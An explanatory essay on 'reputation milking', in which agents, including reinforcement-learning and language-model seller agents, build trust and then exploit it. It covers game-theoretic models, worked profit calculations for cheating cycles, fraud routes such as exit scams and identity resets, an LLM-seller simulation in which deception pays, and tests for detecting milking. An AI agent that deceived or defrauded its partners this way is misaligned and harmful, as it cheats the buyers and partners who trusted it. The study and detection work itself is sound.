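# Reputation milking: when learning agents build trust and then exploit it

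## What is reputation milking?

Reputation milking is the practice of earning a good reputation through good conduct and then profiting from it through conduct that damages it. For example, an online market might have a seller agent, a program that lists goods, takes payment and ships orders without a person deciding each sale. The agent delivers what it promised in its first fifty sales, and the buyers rate it well. From the fifty-first sale on, it ships cheap substitutes at the old price to buyers who chose it for its score. These dishonest sales make up for the effort and good stock that went into the honest ones, for as long as the score stays high enough to attract buyers. If the agent then delivers honestly until its score recovers, and cheats again, the milking has become a build-then-exploit cycle.

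The idea comes from the study of firms and their customers. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the economic theory, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) describe a player's incentive to "build, maintain, or milk his reputation". Computer scientists who study online markets have other names for this behaviour. In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru call participants who behave honestly at first and abuse the system later "traitors". In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) treat reputation as a form of capital in markets where software agents sell to people and to each other. An agent can maintain its reputation to attract business, or liquidate it for a large immediate gain and lose the business that would have followed.

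### Repeated dealings and a public record

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of the temptation to cheat. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, which means breaking the expected cooperation for an immediate gain. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. If they meet only once, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate. In a repeated game, players face this choice every round, and what they do now can change how others act later. Mailath and Samuelson note that sufficiently patient players can then cooperate in every round, provided that after any defection both players defect from then on.

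The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how patient an agent is. A dollar that arrives one period from now is worth β dollars to the agent today. At β = 0.9, a dollar that arrives in ten periods is worth about 35 cents today. At β = 0.5, it is worth about a tenth of a cent, so an agent with that discount factor will give up very little today to protect its reputation.

Trade is more lopsided than the prisoner's dilemma, because once the buyer has paid, usually only the seller can still cheat. Mailath and Samuelson model this with a "product-choice" game. A firm chooses high or low effort, and a customer chooses between a customised product, which is a good buy only if effort is high, and a safer standard one.

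| | Customer trusts the firm (customised product) | Customer is wary (standard product) |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | firm 2, customer 3 | firm 0, customer 2 |
| Low effort | firm 3, customer 0 | firm 1, customer 1 |

Low effort earns the firm one unit more whether or not the customer trusts it, so in a single round the firm shirks, the customer expects this and withholds trust, and each gets 1. Trust adds two units to the firm's payoff at either effort level. A firm that could convince customers it would make an effort would therefore gain, but it would then always be tempted to shirk and collect 3 instead of 2.

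Fifty honest deliveries give customers a reason to trust the fifty-first if they allow some chance, however small, that the firm is of a type that always makes an effort. Each honest sale then raises their estimate of that chance. In the plain repeated game, which has no such type, the situation after fifty honest rounds is identical to the situation at the start, so customers have no reason to think high effort is any likelier than before. An ordinary, profit-seeking firm can build customers' belief that it is the type that always makes an effort by imitating that type, and later exploit it.

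In online markets, possible partners make much of this inference from a reputation score, a public number or record that summarises an agent's past conduct. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes several ways to compute one. The beta reputation system, for example, counts an agent's honest deals, h, and dishonest deals, d, and estimates the probability that the next deal will be honest, usually as (h + 1)/(h + d + 2). A newcomer scores one half, and the seller with fifty honest sales scores 51/52, or 98 per cent. One dishonest sale lowers that seller's score to 96 per cent, five lower it to 89 and ten to 82, so the first frauds have little effect on the score of a seller with a long good record.

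A single reputation score doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so Gatta and colleagues separate the level of a reputation from its maturity, the depth of the record behind it. They assume that agents with more of either attract more business. This requires partner choice, meaning that agents decide whom to deal with and a bad score leads to less future business. If a platform assigned sellers to buyers at random and at fixed prices, a seller would gain nothing from a good score and so would have no advantage to exploit.

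The two main kinds of agent are reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents. A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards. In the simple version that Kerr and Cohen describe, the agent keeps an expected outcome for each available action, picks the action with the highest expectation, and updates that expectation after seeing the actual outcome. A language-model agent is a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, combined with tools, prompts and control logic, which Mittal (2026) calls a scaffold in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*. It reads the rules of the market and its own past results as text and writes out what it will do. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which the sellers are language-model agents. They run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions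 to maximise profit over ten rounds and a memory of the rounds already played.

### How an agent spends its reputation

Four of the routes below follow weaknesses that Kerr and Cohen identified in reputation systems. Plain defection and the hard demand complete the list.

- Defection while staying in the market: a seller with a 98 per cent score starts to ship one faulty item in ten and goes on trading under the same name.
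- Defection just before exit: a seller that will close on Friday takes payment for a week of orders and ships none of them.
- Good conduct on small deals followed by cheating on a large one: a seller delivers forty phone cases as described, then keeps the money for a laptop.
- Cheating during the delay before ratings appear: buyers need two weeks to find out that a parcel is not coming, and the seller cheats everyone who orders in those two weeks.
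- Identity reset after cheating: a seller whose score has collapsed abandons the account, opens a new one the same evening and starts again.
- Hard demands: a supplier with a faultless record, which used to split the gains of a joint job equally, announces that it now wants 80 per cent, and the partner pays because the alternative is a stranger.

Each route depends on some feature of the market. Cheating on the large sale works where every rating counts the same regardless of the sale's value. The delay helps a seller where buyers pay before they receive the goods. Exit depends very little on the market, because an agent that is leaving no longer needs its good reputation. Kerr and Cohen consider exit extremely difficult to combat.

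In practice, agents combine these routes. In one attack that Kerr and Cohen programmed, a seller behaves honestly for 45 days, cheats for 15, and then abandons its accounts for new ones. Buyers in this market take 14 days to learn that they have been cheated. In another attack, the seller delivers on small sales and cheats on large ones, but keeps its ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum so that it never has to leave. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) uses the term *sudden exit* for one large fraud followed by immediate departure. Gatta and colleagues treat identity reset as one case of a more general event. After the fraud, their agent restarts from a "penalized state", which may be a new identity or the old one with a ruined record. In either case, the agent loses future business and pays some direct cost to get back into the market.

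Reputation milking excludes cases where the agent exploits trust it never earned. Kerr and Cohen also tested sellers that open an account, cheat from the first sale and then move to a new account. These sellers exploit the trust that buyers give newcomers. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that reputable sellers command higher prices, but a seller that charges more and still delivers isn't milking its reputation, because it profits from that reputation without depleting it. Demanding harsh terms counts as milking only if it damages the agent's standing, for instance because partners who accepted them once go elsewhere the next time. The agent's reputation score may not reflect that damage if buyers rate only delivery and not the terms of the deal.

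### What resembles milking

Market data often show only a run of good ratings followed by some bad ones, which can happen in several innocent ways. An agent that fails one order in ten at random has about one chance in eight of completing any given twenty orders without a fault. Its next failure then comes at a high score, and a chart of the score over time can look very much like a milking cycle. Language-model agents also make a kind of error that is easy to mistake for fraud, which Mittal calls "confident-wrong". The agent returns a fluent, well-formed but false answer with no sign of doubt, such as a contract summary that mixes up which party indemnifies which. It gains nothing from the error and does not intend to deceive. Agents with the same training data tend to make such errors on the same inputs, so a burst of bad ratings that hits several agents at once suggests a common cause.

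A decline in ability is harder to tell apart from milking. A seller agent whose product knowledge slowly goes out of date does worse late in its career, when its record is longest and its score is probably highest. Delegation can have the same effect. Mittal calculates that if an agent begins to pass its work down a chain of three others, each right 85 per cent of the time, the final answer is right only about 61 per cent of the time, even though none of the agents has cheated.

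Quality drops more sharply, often overnight, when a provider silently replaces the underlying model and leaves the advertisement unchanged. If the provider chose a cheaper model because the agent's score was high enough to withstand worse work, then the provider is milking the reputation, even though each model performed as well as it could. The analysis in that case has to cover both the agent and whoever controls it.

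Lastly, some agents cheat regardless of their reputation score. Kerr and Cohen used a comparison group of sellers who cheated at random on half of their sales. Until the ratings arrive, such an agent can look like one that has only just started cheating.

### A test for milking

Two conditions together distinguish milking from most of these cases. The agent's behavior must worsen as its score rises, and this pattern must disappear when the score is hidden or has no effect on future business.

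For the first condition, an observer compares the same agent at low and high scores, on deals of similar size and difficulty. Random error and constant cheating don't meet this condition, because their failure rates are the same at every score. A decline in ability or a change of model can meet it, because scores tend to rise with time. The second condition rules these out, because an agent with stale knowledge gets worse on the same schedule whether or not anyone can see its score. For hard demands, the observer compares the share the agent asks for instead of the quality it delivers. For defection before exit, the observer has to rely mainly on the second condition, because the approaching end sets off the cheating and the high score only coincides with it.

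An agent with no reputation to earn has no reason to be honest, even on the first sale. The contrast between early and late conduct should therefore disappear, and cheating may well increase.

The experimenter must hide the score from the agent's partners, since an agent that cannot see its own score can still count its satisfied customers. The agent must also have had a chance to learn, by instruction or experience, that the score has no effect, or it will continue to act as if it mattered. The market of Lei and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Their buyers have so much money that every listed item sells, and ratings change neither sales nor prices. A seller earns $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high quality and $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality one, so it profits most by deceiving in every round. Deception in that market is therefore poor evidence of milking in the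 strict sense. But the instructions warn sellers that buyers have limited budgets and may not buy everything, and a seller that believes the warning could reasonably protect its ratings anyway.

Overload is an honest cause that can satisfy both conditions. A better reputation brings more requests and more valuable tasks, and an agent that takes on too much delivers worse work. Its work would stop suffering if the score brought in no business. An experimenter can rule out overload by holding the number and difficulty of orders fixed while the score varies.

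### Plans and trial and error

An agent that passes the test changes its behavior depending on what its score is worth, but it does not need a plan. The attackers in Kerr and Cohen's simulations had none. They followed a schedule of honest and dishonest days that Kerr and Cohen wrote, and whose lengths they say they chose arbitrarily. Kerr and Cohen also describe an earlier technique in which an agent has a set of ready-made action sequences and picks each with a probability proportional to the reward it has brought so far. If one of those sequences were a build-then-exploit cycle and it brought rewards, the agent would use it more and more often.

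A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to alternate between building and exploiting its reputation without being given that sequence or representing it as a whole. Suppose it estimates the value of honest and dishonest delivery separately at each level of its reputation score. It may learn that honesty is worth more when its score is low, because busier periods followed, and that cheating is worth more when its score is high. If it chooses the option with the higher estimate each time, it builds its reputation, exploits it and builds it again.

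Language-model agents can write down their plans, and Lei and colleagues ask their sellers about their intentions before each move. The answers are useful evidence, but an agent may announce a plan and not carry it out, or carry out one it never announced. Researchers can also test an agent's behaviour by changing its future prospects while leaving its past rewards alone, for example by announcing that ratings will stop after the next round. An agent that was building its reputation for later use should stop building it almost at once. An agent that learned the cycle by trial and error will continue until new rewards have corrected its expectations. The cheated buyer loses the same amount in both cases, but the remedies differ. Announcing a penalty can deter an agent that plans, while a trial-and-error learner has to receive the penalty, perhaps many times, before its behaviour changes.

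## When does it pay to build a reputation and then spend it?

Whether an agent does better by keeping a good reputation score or exploiting it depends on how much extra income cheating brings, how much income the agent loses while its score is low, how long the score takes to recover and how much the agent values later income. These factors are easiest to compare if a given score always brings the same amount of business. Buyers who foresee the cheating could change the result by distrusting even agents with good scores.

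### A market with three scores

In an invented market, an agent's score is 0, 1 or 2. Honesty raises the score by one, up to 2, and cheating drops it to 0.

| Score | Profit from honesty | Profit from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |

An agent that starts at score 2 and stays honest earns 2 in every period, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 at a discount factor of β = 0.9. An agent that cheats whenever its score is 2 earns 6, then 0, then 1, before returning to score 2. If V is the value of repeating this cycle, measured at the moment of cheating, then V = 6 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729V, so V is about 25.1, or about a quarter more than the value of permanent honesty.

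A single act of cheating at score 2 gains the agent 4 immediately. The agent then earns 0 instead of 2 in the next period and 1 instead of 2 in the period after that, a discounted loss of 1.8 + 0.81 = 2.61. The gain exceeds the loss every time the agent returns to score 2. A more patient agent would also cheat there, because the loss is only 3 even without discounting. Waiting for score 2 is better than cheating earlier. Starting from score 1, cheating at every opportunity is worth about 15.8, while waiting for score 2 and cheating there is worth about 23.6.

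Now suppose the agent must spend one extra unpaid period at the bottom before its score starts to rise, perhaps because buyers ignore it for a while. At β = 0.9, each act of cheating then costs 1.8 + 1.62 + 0.73 = 4.15 in later income, slightly more than the 4 it gains. The cycle is worth about 19.6, which is less than honesty is worth. At β = 0.8, each act of cheating costs only 3.39 with the same delay, so the cycle is again worth more than honesty.

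| Plan, starting from score 2 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty in every period | 20 | 10 |
| Cheating at every return to score 2 | 25.1 | 13.6 |
| The same, with one extra unpaid period | 19.6 | 11.0 |

With the extra period, the agent does better by staying honest if β is above about 0.88. Patience therefore protects buyers in this market only if the score recovers slowly enough. If it recovers in two periods, even the most patient agent does better by cheating.

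### Reputation as something to steal with

At scores 1 and 2, cheating brings in three times the honest profit, so a better score raises both the gain from cheating and the loss that follows. Gatta and colleagues study which of the two grows faster. In their model, the volume of business that clients entrust to an agent, v, is determined by the level of its reputation, F, and the depth of its record, M. Both F and M range from 0 to 1. For their numerical work they set v equal to the square root of F × M, so an agent needs both to attract much business. An agent with a perfect reputation and almost no record (F = 1, M = 0.01) attracts a volume of 0.1, while one with a good reputation and a long record (F = 0.81, M = 0.64) attracts 0.72.

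An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of volume and decides how much to spend on the quality of its work. Better work brings better ratings, and each new rating enters the level with a fixed weight. A dishonest agent takes a share θ of the volume, pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and continues from a penalised state. Leaving out any deposit that the agent might forfeit, the two choices are worth:

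- honesty: f × v, minus the cost of quality, plus β times the value of next period's reputation;
- stealing: θ × v, minus the cost of re-entry, plus β times the value of the penalised state.

Gatta and colleagues define an agent's temptation as the value of stealing minus the value of honesty. A better reputation raises the immediate gain from stealing, because there is more to take, but it also raises the future income the agent would lose by stealing.

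The comparison is simple if scores move very slowly and a thief has to start again as a newcomer. In the limit, an honest agent keeps its current reputation indefinitely and spends nothing on quality, because quality no longer affects its rating. It earns f × v in every period, which is worth f × v/(1 − β). A thief collects θ × v once and then has a newcomer's small business, however good its reputation was. Each additional unit of volume therefore adds θ to the value of stealing and f/(1 − β) to the value of honesty, so the temptation to steal rises with reputation when θ is larger than f/(1 − β).

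Gatta and colleagues set θ at 0.7 and f at 0.06 in their baseline, so one theft brings in the same amount as 11.7 periods of fees. The turning point is a discount factor of about 0.914, where all present and future fees are worth as much as one theft. A better reputation makes the agent more tempted to steal below this point and less tempted above it.

This condition determines whether temptation rises or falls with reputation, but not whether stealing is the best choice. The formula also includes a re-entry cost, 0.05 in the baseline, and a newcomer's volume of 0.01. With these numbers and β = 0.9, stealing is the better choice only when the agent's volume exceeds about 0.45. At β = 0.91, temptation still rises with reputation, but the threshold is about 1.32 and the maximum volume is 1, so an agent this patient stays honest at every reputation.

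In this limit the thief never rebuilds its reputation, so the calculation describes a single liquidation rather than a cycle. In the three-score market, cheating brings in only three times the honest profit. At β = 0.9, the agent would gain 4 and lose 18 by cheating if its score never recovered, but it cheats because its score recovers so quickly.

Gatta and colleagues examined what happens when scores move faster by solving the full problem numerically on a grid of reputation levels and depths. They began with β = 0.9 and a weight of 0.001 on new information in both the level and the depth. Temptation rose with reputation, and the boundary between honesty and stealing almost matched the simple formula's prediction. As they raised the weights through 0.01 and 0.1 to 0.2, the boundary moved away from that prediction, and in parts of the grid a better reputation no longer increased temptation.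 The formula is therefore a guide to markets where scores reflect a long history of ratings, and is less reliable where a few recent ratings can change a score substantially.

They also found that stealing was the best choice in a smaller share of reputation states for more patient agents. That share was also generally smaller when a thief had to restart under a new identity than when it kept the old one, because a thief that keeps its identity also keeps most of its reputation. The restart here is compulsory, unlike the identity resets often used to escape punishment.

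The agent with a volume of 0.72 can keep most of it after a theft. Suppose that new information has a weight of 0.1 and that buyers respond to the theft with a single rating of zero. The agent's level falls from 0.81 to 0.73, but its depth rises from 0.64 to 0.66 because depth depends on the amount of activity, not on honesty. Its volume is then 0.69, a loss of about 4 per cent, whereas a newcomer's volume would be 0.01. The agent has taken 0.50, about twelve times its honest fee of 0.043, and can steal again in the next period.

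Gatta and colleagues prove that letting reputation survive misconduct encourages misconduct, if the value of each future state is held fixed and the surviving reputation is at least as good as a newcomer's. In a full comparison of the two markets, the future values also differ, so Gatta and colleagues rely on the numerical solution for that case. The result matters for platforms that count a fraud as one more bad rating, because one bad rating does little damage to a long record, and there is most to steal when the record is long.

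Even an agent that never steals may lower the quality of its work as its reputation improves. In Gatta and colleagues' model of permanently honest agents, the most profitable quality never rises with the level of the reputation and never falls with its depth. An agent with a high rating gains less from improving it further, so it can spend less on quality. A deeper record makes any given rating more valuable, which gives the agent a reason to spend more.

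### Building a poor reputation and consuming a good one

In Gatta and colleagues' model, the agent either steals everything within reach or stays honest. Smaller betrayals need a model in which the agent loses only some of its standing each time. In *Fooling Some of the People Some of the Time*, an Oxford working paper, Mell (2015) studies an agent that meets a new customer in every round. A fixed number of the agent's past actions are kept on record. Each customer hears about one of them, picked at random, and trusts the agent if that action was honest. If seven of ten recorded actions were honest, the next customer has a 70% chance of trusting the agent. Each new action replaces a randomly chosen one on the record.

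The agent's profit depends on its own conduct and on whether the customer trusts it:

| | Customer trusts the agent | Customer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cheats | a | c |
| Agent is honest | b | d |

Mell assumes that a > b > c > d. The agent therefore gains a − b by cheating a trusting customer and c − d by cheating a wary one. If a − b is larger than c − d and the agent is moderately patient, its best plan is to behave honestly when its reputation is below a cut-off and cheat when its reputation is at or above it.

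As the agent's reputation improves, more of its customers trust it, so the average gain from cheating rises from c − d towards a − b. The value of having one more honest action in the market's memory does not rise as fast, so beyond a certain reputation the agent gains more by cheating than by improving its record.

With a = 5, b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0, cheating gains 2 with a trusting customer and 1 with a wary one. For ten remembered actions and β = 0.9, Mell's formula gives a cut-off of seven, so the agent cheats when at least seven of those actions are honest and otherwise builds its reputation. In the long run it alternates between six and seven honest actions in memory, cheats in about four rounds out of eleven, and meets a trusting customer nearly two times in three. It would always cheat if β were below about 0.77 and always be honest if β were above about 0.95.

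The firm in Mailath and Samuelson's product-choice game is a borderline case, because it gains the same from low effort with either kind of customer, so a − b equals c − d. Mell shows that the cut-off then disappears. The firm is honest at every reputation if it is patient enough, and otherwise it cheats at every reputation. With ten remembered actions, the dividing line is a β of about 0.91. In this model, the firm builds trust and then exploits it only if trust makes cheating more profitable, for instance because trusting customers place larger orders.

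When c − d is larger than a − b, the pattern reverses. A moderately patient agent builds a good reputation until it is perfect and lets a poor one fall to zero, because it gives up the most by being honest when few people trust it. Its final reputation therefore depends on its starting one. Mell takes this as a reason to give people the benefit of the doubt when nothing is known about them. That advice is sensible in this case, but when temptation grows with trust, an agent that starts with a perfect record begins to cheat immediately.

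The cut-off also depends on how many actions the market remembers and which of them customers hear about. If the market in the example remembered twenty actions instead of ten, each honest action would matter half as much, and the agent would start to cheat once four of the twenty were honest. Mell considers an agent that hires a public relations specialist, who makes sure customers hear about an honest action as long as the market remembers one. That agent never behaves honestly while two or more honest actions remain in memory, since one is enough to win every customer.

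Other models have produced similar patterns from different assumptions. *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2011) models agents whose temptation to betray varies from one encounter to the next, and whose public record shows only how many times they have betrayed someone. The fewer of these black marks an agent has, the more likely it is to betray.

*Stochastic Optimal Control for Online Seller under Reputational Mechanisms* (Bradonjić, Causley and Cohen, 2011) finds a switching point even for a seller that never cheats. The seller can put its spare effort into pleasing past customers, with small gifts or personal emails, or into shipping orders early so that the marketplace releases its payment sooner. It does best to focus on past customers while its reputation is below a certain level and on early shipping once its reputation is above that level.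 Random events and gradual decay move its reputation back and forth across that level, so the seller repeatedly switches between the two. To an outside observer, this might look much like milking, although every buyer receives what they paid for.

### Wide cycles or a steady level

Mell's agent ends up staying close to one reputation instead of swinging between a good one and a bad one. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026) ask in *Dynamic Persuasion* whether wide swings can ever earn more. Their example is a seller of refurbished phones. When a phone is in poor condition, the seller either admits it and loses the sale or lists the phone as excellent. Admitting it raises the seller's score, while a lie lowers the score if someone detects it and otherwise doesn't affect it. Buyers treat the score as the seller's actual rate of honesty.

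Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that if the score moves slowly, no plan earns more in the long run than holding the score at the single best level. This covers build-then-exploit cycles of any width, and plans that depend on the whole history or on chance. While the seller is honest, it gives up sales to raise its score, and while it lies, it gains extra sales as its score falls. In the proof, the amount of sales lost or gained for each point of score depends only on the current score. A complete cycle returns the score to where it started, so these losses and gains cancel out. The seller therefore earns an average of what it would earn by holding each of the levels it passed through, and that average can't exceed what it would earn at the best of them.

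In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's main numerical case, three phones in ten are good and the market detects three lies in ten. The seller does best with a score of about 0.77, which it can hold by lying about half of its poor phones. It then sells in 42 per cent of periods, compared with 30 per cent if it always told the truth or always lied. When they simulated plans that built the score up to one level and then spent it down to another, the best plans kept the two levels within 0.06 of each other.

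The whole gain comes from the undetected lies. If buyers know how many lies go unrecorded and adjust for them when reading the score, the seller can do no better in this limit than to be always honest or always deceptive.

This result differs from the one in the three-score market, where the cycle beat permanent honesty by a wide margin, because the phone seller can adjust its cheating more finely. Its score moves in small steps, so it can cheat a little and keep the same score. In the three-score market, a single offence destroys the whole score, so the agent can't cheat a little at a steady rate. It has to cheat in bursts and rebuild its score after each one. Severe penalties for a single offence may therefore produce cycles where mild ones would produce steady, low-level fraud, although they can also make honesty the better choice, as they did when the recovery took one period longer.

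Arcaklioglu and Eksin's result also depends on the seller's gain being proportional to how often it lies, and on the seller being able to switch between honesty and lying at no cost. In their simulations, wide swings were profitable when each switch had a fixed cost, since the seller then had reason to switch less often. Cycles were also profitable when demand was seasonal. A toy seller, for example, could build its score in the autumn and spend it in December, when each lie reaches more buyers.

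Running a score down once can still be profitable, even where repeatedly building it up and running it down is not. A simulated seller that started with a score of 0.95, well above the best level, made about seven extra sales as its score fell, while one that started at 0.05 gave up about eleven as its score rose. An agent that inherits a reputation above the best level will therefore run it down to that level and stay there.

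The steady level complicates attempts to detect milking. When the score moves slowly, a seller that lies about half of its poor phones regardless of its score earns nearly the same as one that lies only when its score is above the best level. The first seller's lying does not depend on its score, so the test would not classify it as milking, even though its buyers are no better off than the second seller's.

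### Hard demands

All of these agents profit because the partner learns about the cheating too late. When an agent makes a hard demand, however, the partner can see before accepting that the agent wants a larger share. The following analysis is original and uses an invented example, not a published model.

A finished job is worth 20 to the partner and costs the supplier 10. At a price of 15, each side gains 5. The partner could instead hire a stranger, who also charges 15 in advance but delivers only nine times in ten. The partner would expect to gain 0.9 × 20 − 15 = 3 from the stranger. A supplier with a faultless record can therefore charge up to 17 before the partner prefers the stranger. The extra 2 equals the partner's expected loss from the stranger's one-in-ten chance of failing to deliver, 0.1 × 20.

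If the supplier asks for 18, which would give it 80 per cent of the gains, the partner hires the stranger and the supplier earns nothing. Partner choice therefore punishes the demand before any money changes hands, but it can punish defection only afterwards. A supplier that agrees to 15, takes the payment and does no work earns 15 instead of 5 before the partner can go elsewhere.

Losing the partner's future jobs is also more likely to outweigh the gain from a hard demand than the gain from defection. At β = 0.9, the supplier loses 4.5 if the partner takes its next job elsewhere at the ordinary price, 8.6 if it takes the next two, and 12.2 if it takes the next three. The extra 2 from a hard demand doesn't cover the loss of even one job, while the extra 10 from defection covers the loss of two but not three. An agent whose partners have a decent alternative and would resent hard demands should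 therefore avoid making them, even where a well-timed fraud would be profitable.

If the partner needs the job done tomorrow and has no time to find another supplier, its alternative is worth nothing, so it will pay up to 20. The supplier then gains up to 5 more than at the ordinary price, enough to cover losing the next job but not the next two. Hard demands are therefore most attractive when the partner can't leave now and either won't be able to leave later or will soon come back if it does.

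A reputation score may not discourage a supplier from raising its price, because a supplier that charges 17 still delivers exactly what it promised. The score that Arcaklioglu and Eksin describe falls only when someone detects a misrepresentation, and the record that Aperjis and colleagues describe contains only betrayals, so neither would register the higher price. If the supplier meets a new partner every time, it can charge each of them 17 and keep a faultless record. It then earns 7 per period, which at β = 0.9 is worth 70, compared with 50 at the ordinary price.

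The missing information matters less here than it would for fraud, because a new partner can see the price and refuse it. It matters more when the demand comes after the partner has become dependent. A supplier may offer fair terms for a year, wait until the partner has built its systems around the service, and then raise the price sharply at renewal. The supplier has broken no promise, but switching is now expensive for the partner. To protect itself, the partner would have needed to know at the outset how the supplier treated earlier customers at renewal, and a record of deliveries would not show that.

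## Do the cycles survive when partners expect them?

Most of the buyers described so far, including Mell's customers and Arcaklioglu and Eksin's phone buyers, take an agent's record at face value. Economists use equilibrium models to study more careful buyers, who know that a good record may be preparation for a fraud. In an equilibrium, each side's plan is the best reply to the other's. The agent can still cheat, but buyers are right on average about how often it will.

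These models usually assume that buyers are somewhat unsure what kind of agent they face, and a little doubt is enough to make reputation matter. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies a game with a known last round, where reputation cannot matter if everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. Adding a small uncertainty about those payoffs gives players a reason to build a reputation in the early rounds.

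### An enemy that tells the truth

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a client whose adviser may be a friend, who shares the client's interests, or an enemy, who has opposite ones. The client can judge the adviser only by whether past advice proved accurate. An enemy therefore gives good advice on minor matters to become credible, and lies when the stakes are high enough.

A simplified two-round version, with invented numbers, shows what "high enough" means. A client gains the stake by following accurate advice, loses it by following false advice, and gets nothing by ignoring the advice. An enemy gains whatever the client loses, and vice versa. The enemy lies in the last round because it no longer has a reason to be truthful. If the first stake is 10, the enemy loses 10 by telling the truth in the first round and gains 10 by lying. But a lie exposes the enemy, and the client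 then ignores its advice in the second round. Telling the truth first is therefore better for the enemy if the second stake is more than 20. A client who understands all of this may still follow the advice in the second round if the adviser is more likely to be a friend than an enemy.

Suppose instead that the client starts with only a 30 per cent belief that the adviser is a friend, and the second stake is 40. If enemies always told the truth in the first round, accurate advice would not change the client's belief, and the client would ignore the second piece of advice. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth in the first round with probability three in seven. Because enemies sometimes lie in that round, accurate advice raises the client's belief from 30 to 50 per cent, and the client then follows the second piece of advice half the time.

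Sobel's enemy can exploit its reputation only once, because a single lie permanently identifies it as an enemy. For the cycle to repeat, partners must either no longer know about the lie or have reason to think that the agent has changed since.

### What a patient agent can secure

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) calculates how much an agent gains if partners think it might be a committed type, one that always behaves well. The argument is easiest to follow in the product-choice game, where a customer does best to trust the firm if high effort is at least as likely as low effort.

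Suppose customers see the firm's whole history and start with a 1 per cent belief that it is committed to high effort. An ordinary firm decides to imitate a committed one in every round. Customers refuse to trust it only if they think the probability of high effort is below one half. If the firm then makes the effort, their belief that it is committed at least doubles by Bayes' rule, because a committed firm was certain to make it. After six such rounds the belief is at least 64 per cent, and customers have to trust the firm. The number of rounds in which they refuse can't exceed ln(0.01)/ln(0.5), which is about 6.6, whatever they expect an ordinary firm to do.

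In the worst case for the firm, the six wary rounds come first. It earns 0 in each and 2 in every later round, for a discounted average of 2β⁶ per round. That is about 1.88 at β = 0.99, close to the 2 that a trusted, honest firm earns. At β = 0.9 it is only 1.06, barely more than the 1 that the firm could earn without any trust, so the guarantee is worth little to an impatient agent.

This calculation gives a minimum payoff and doesn't show that the firm will be honest, since another plan may earn more. For example, a firm that could commit to high effort just over half the time would keep its customers' trust and earn almost 2.5 per round. But if the record is complete and accurate, one round of low effort proves that the firm isn't committed to high effort, and later good conduct can't undo that proof.

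### Why reputations fade

Real records contain errors. Honest sellers get bad ratings when the post loses a parcel, and dishonest ones get good ratings from buyers who don't notice the substitute. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proved that, under fairly general conditions, an agent that wants to milk its reputation repeatedly can't maintain a false one forever, even though no single bad rating proves anything. Customers eventually become almost certain that such an agent is an ordinary firm.

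Suppose that high effort produces a good outcome nine times in ten and low effort six times in ten, and that customers are 90 per cent sure the firm is committed to high effort. If they expect even an ordinary firm to choose high effort 99 times in 100, a bad outcome lowers their belief only to 89.7 per cent, because both types would produce it about equally often. An ordinary firm then loses almost nothing by shirking, so it shirks, contrary to what customers expected. If they expect an ordinary firm always to shirk, one bad outcome lowers their belief to 69 per cent, and a long series of outcomes will expose the firm. A false reputation could last only if customers stopped learning from outcomes, which would require an ordinary firm to behave like a committed one. But it has no reason to do so once outcomes no longer affect what customers believe.

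The eventual fading of reputations is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's minimum payoff, because it can take a very long time. A patient firm may collect most of what its reputation is worth before customers learn what it is really like. Its reputation can rise and fall before then, through luck or its own conduct, but it doesn't keep returning to a high level forever.

### How trust comes back

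In *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan, 2006), a government promises low taxes, and citizens decide how much to invest. A trustworthy government always keeps the promise, while an opportunistic one may seize what citizens have invested. From time to time, a government of one type replaces a government of the other, and citizens can't see the change. This gives them a reason to forgive a betrayal, since a trustworthy government may have taken over.

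When a government seizes their investment, citizens know that it is opportunistic at the time. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a trustworthy government replaces it before the next period. Citizens then start that period believing there is a 5 per cent chance that their government is trustworthy. If they expect an opportunist to keep its promise half the time, a kept promise raises this belief to 9.5 per cent. The chance of another replacement raises it to about 14 per cent by the start of the following period, ignoring the chance that an opportunist replaces a trustworthy government. Investment recovers slowly as the belief rises, until there is again a lot to seize.

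Citizens can't predict when the next betrayal will come. If they could, they would not invest that day, and the government would do better to betray them the day before. An opportunistic government therefore has to betray at random times, and trust has to grow at just the rate that makes waiting another period worth as much as betraying now. The governments in Phelan's model betray erratically and regain trust gradually, a pattern he considered typical of policy in poorer countries. For an online seller, the equivalent of a new government is a new owner or a new model behind the same account.

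The cycles can survive without any change in the agent if customers find it expensive to look into its past. In Liu (2011), *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, each customer deals with a firm once and decides how much of its history to pay for. A good firm always behaves well, while an opportunistic one chooses how to behave. The opportunistic firm builds its reputation until its last offence is further back than customers will look, then exploits them and starts again.

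For example, suppose that 40 per cent of customers check only the latest sale, 30 per cent check the last two and 30 per cent check the last three. Right after a fraud, every customer sees it. After one honest sale, 40 per cent of customers see a clean history. That share rises to 70 per cent after two honest sales and 100 per cent after three. The firm can then cheat the most customers and gains nothing by waiting longer, even though anyone who checked a fourth sale would find the fraud.

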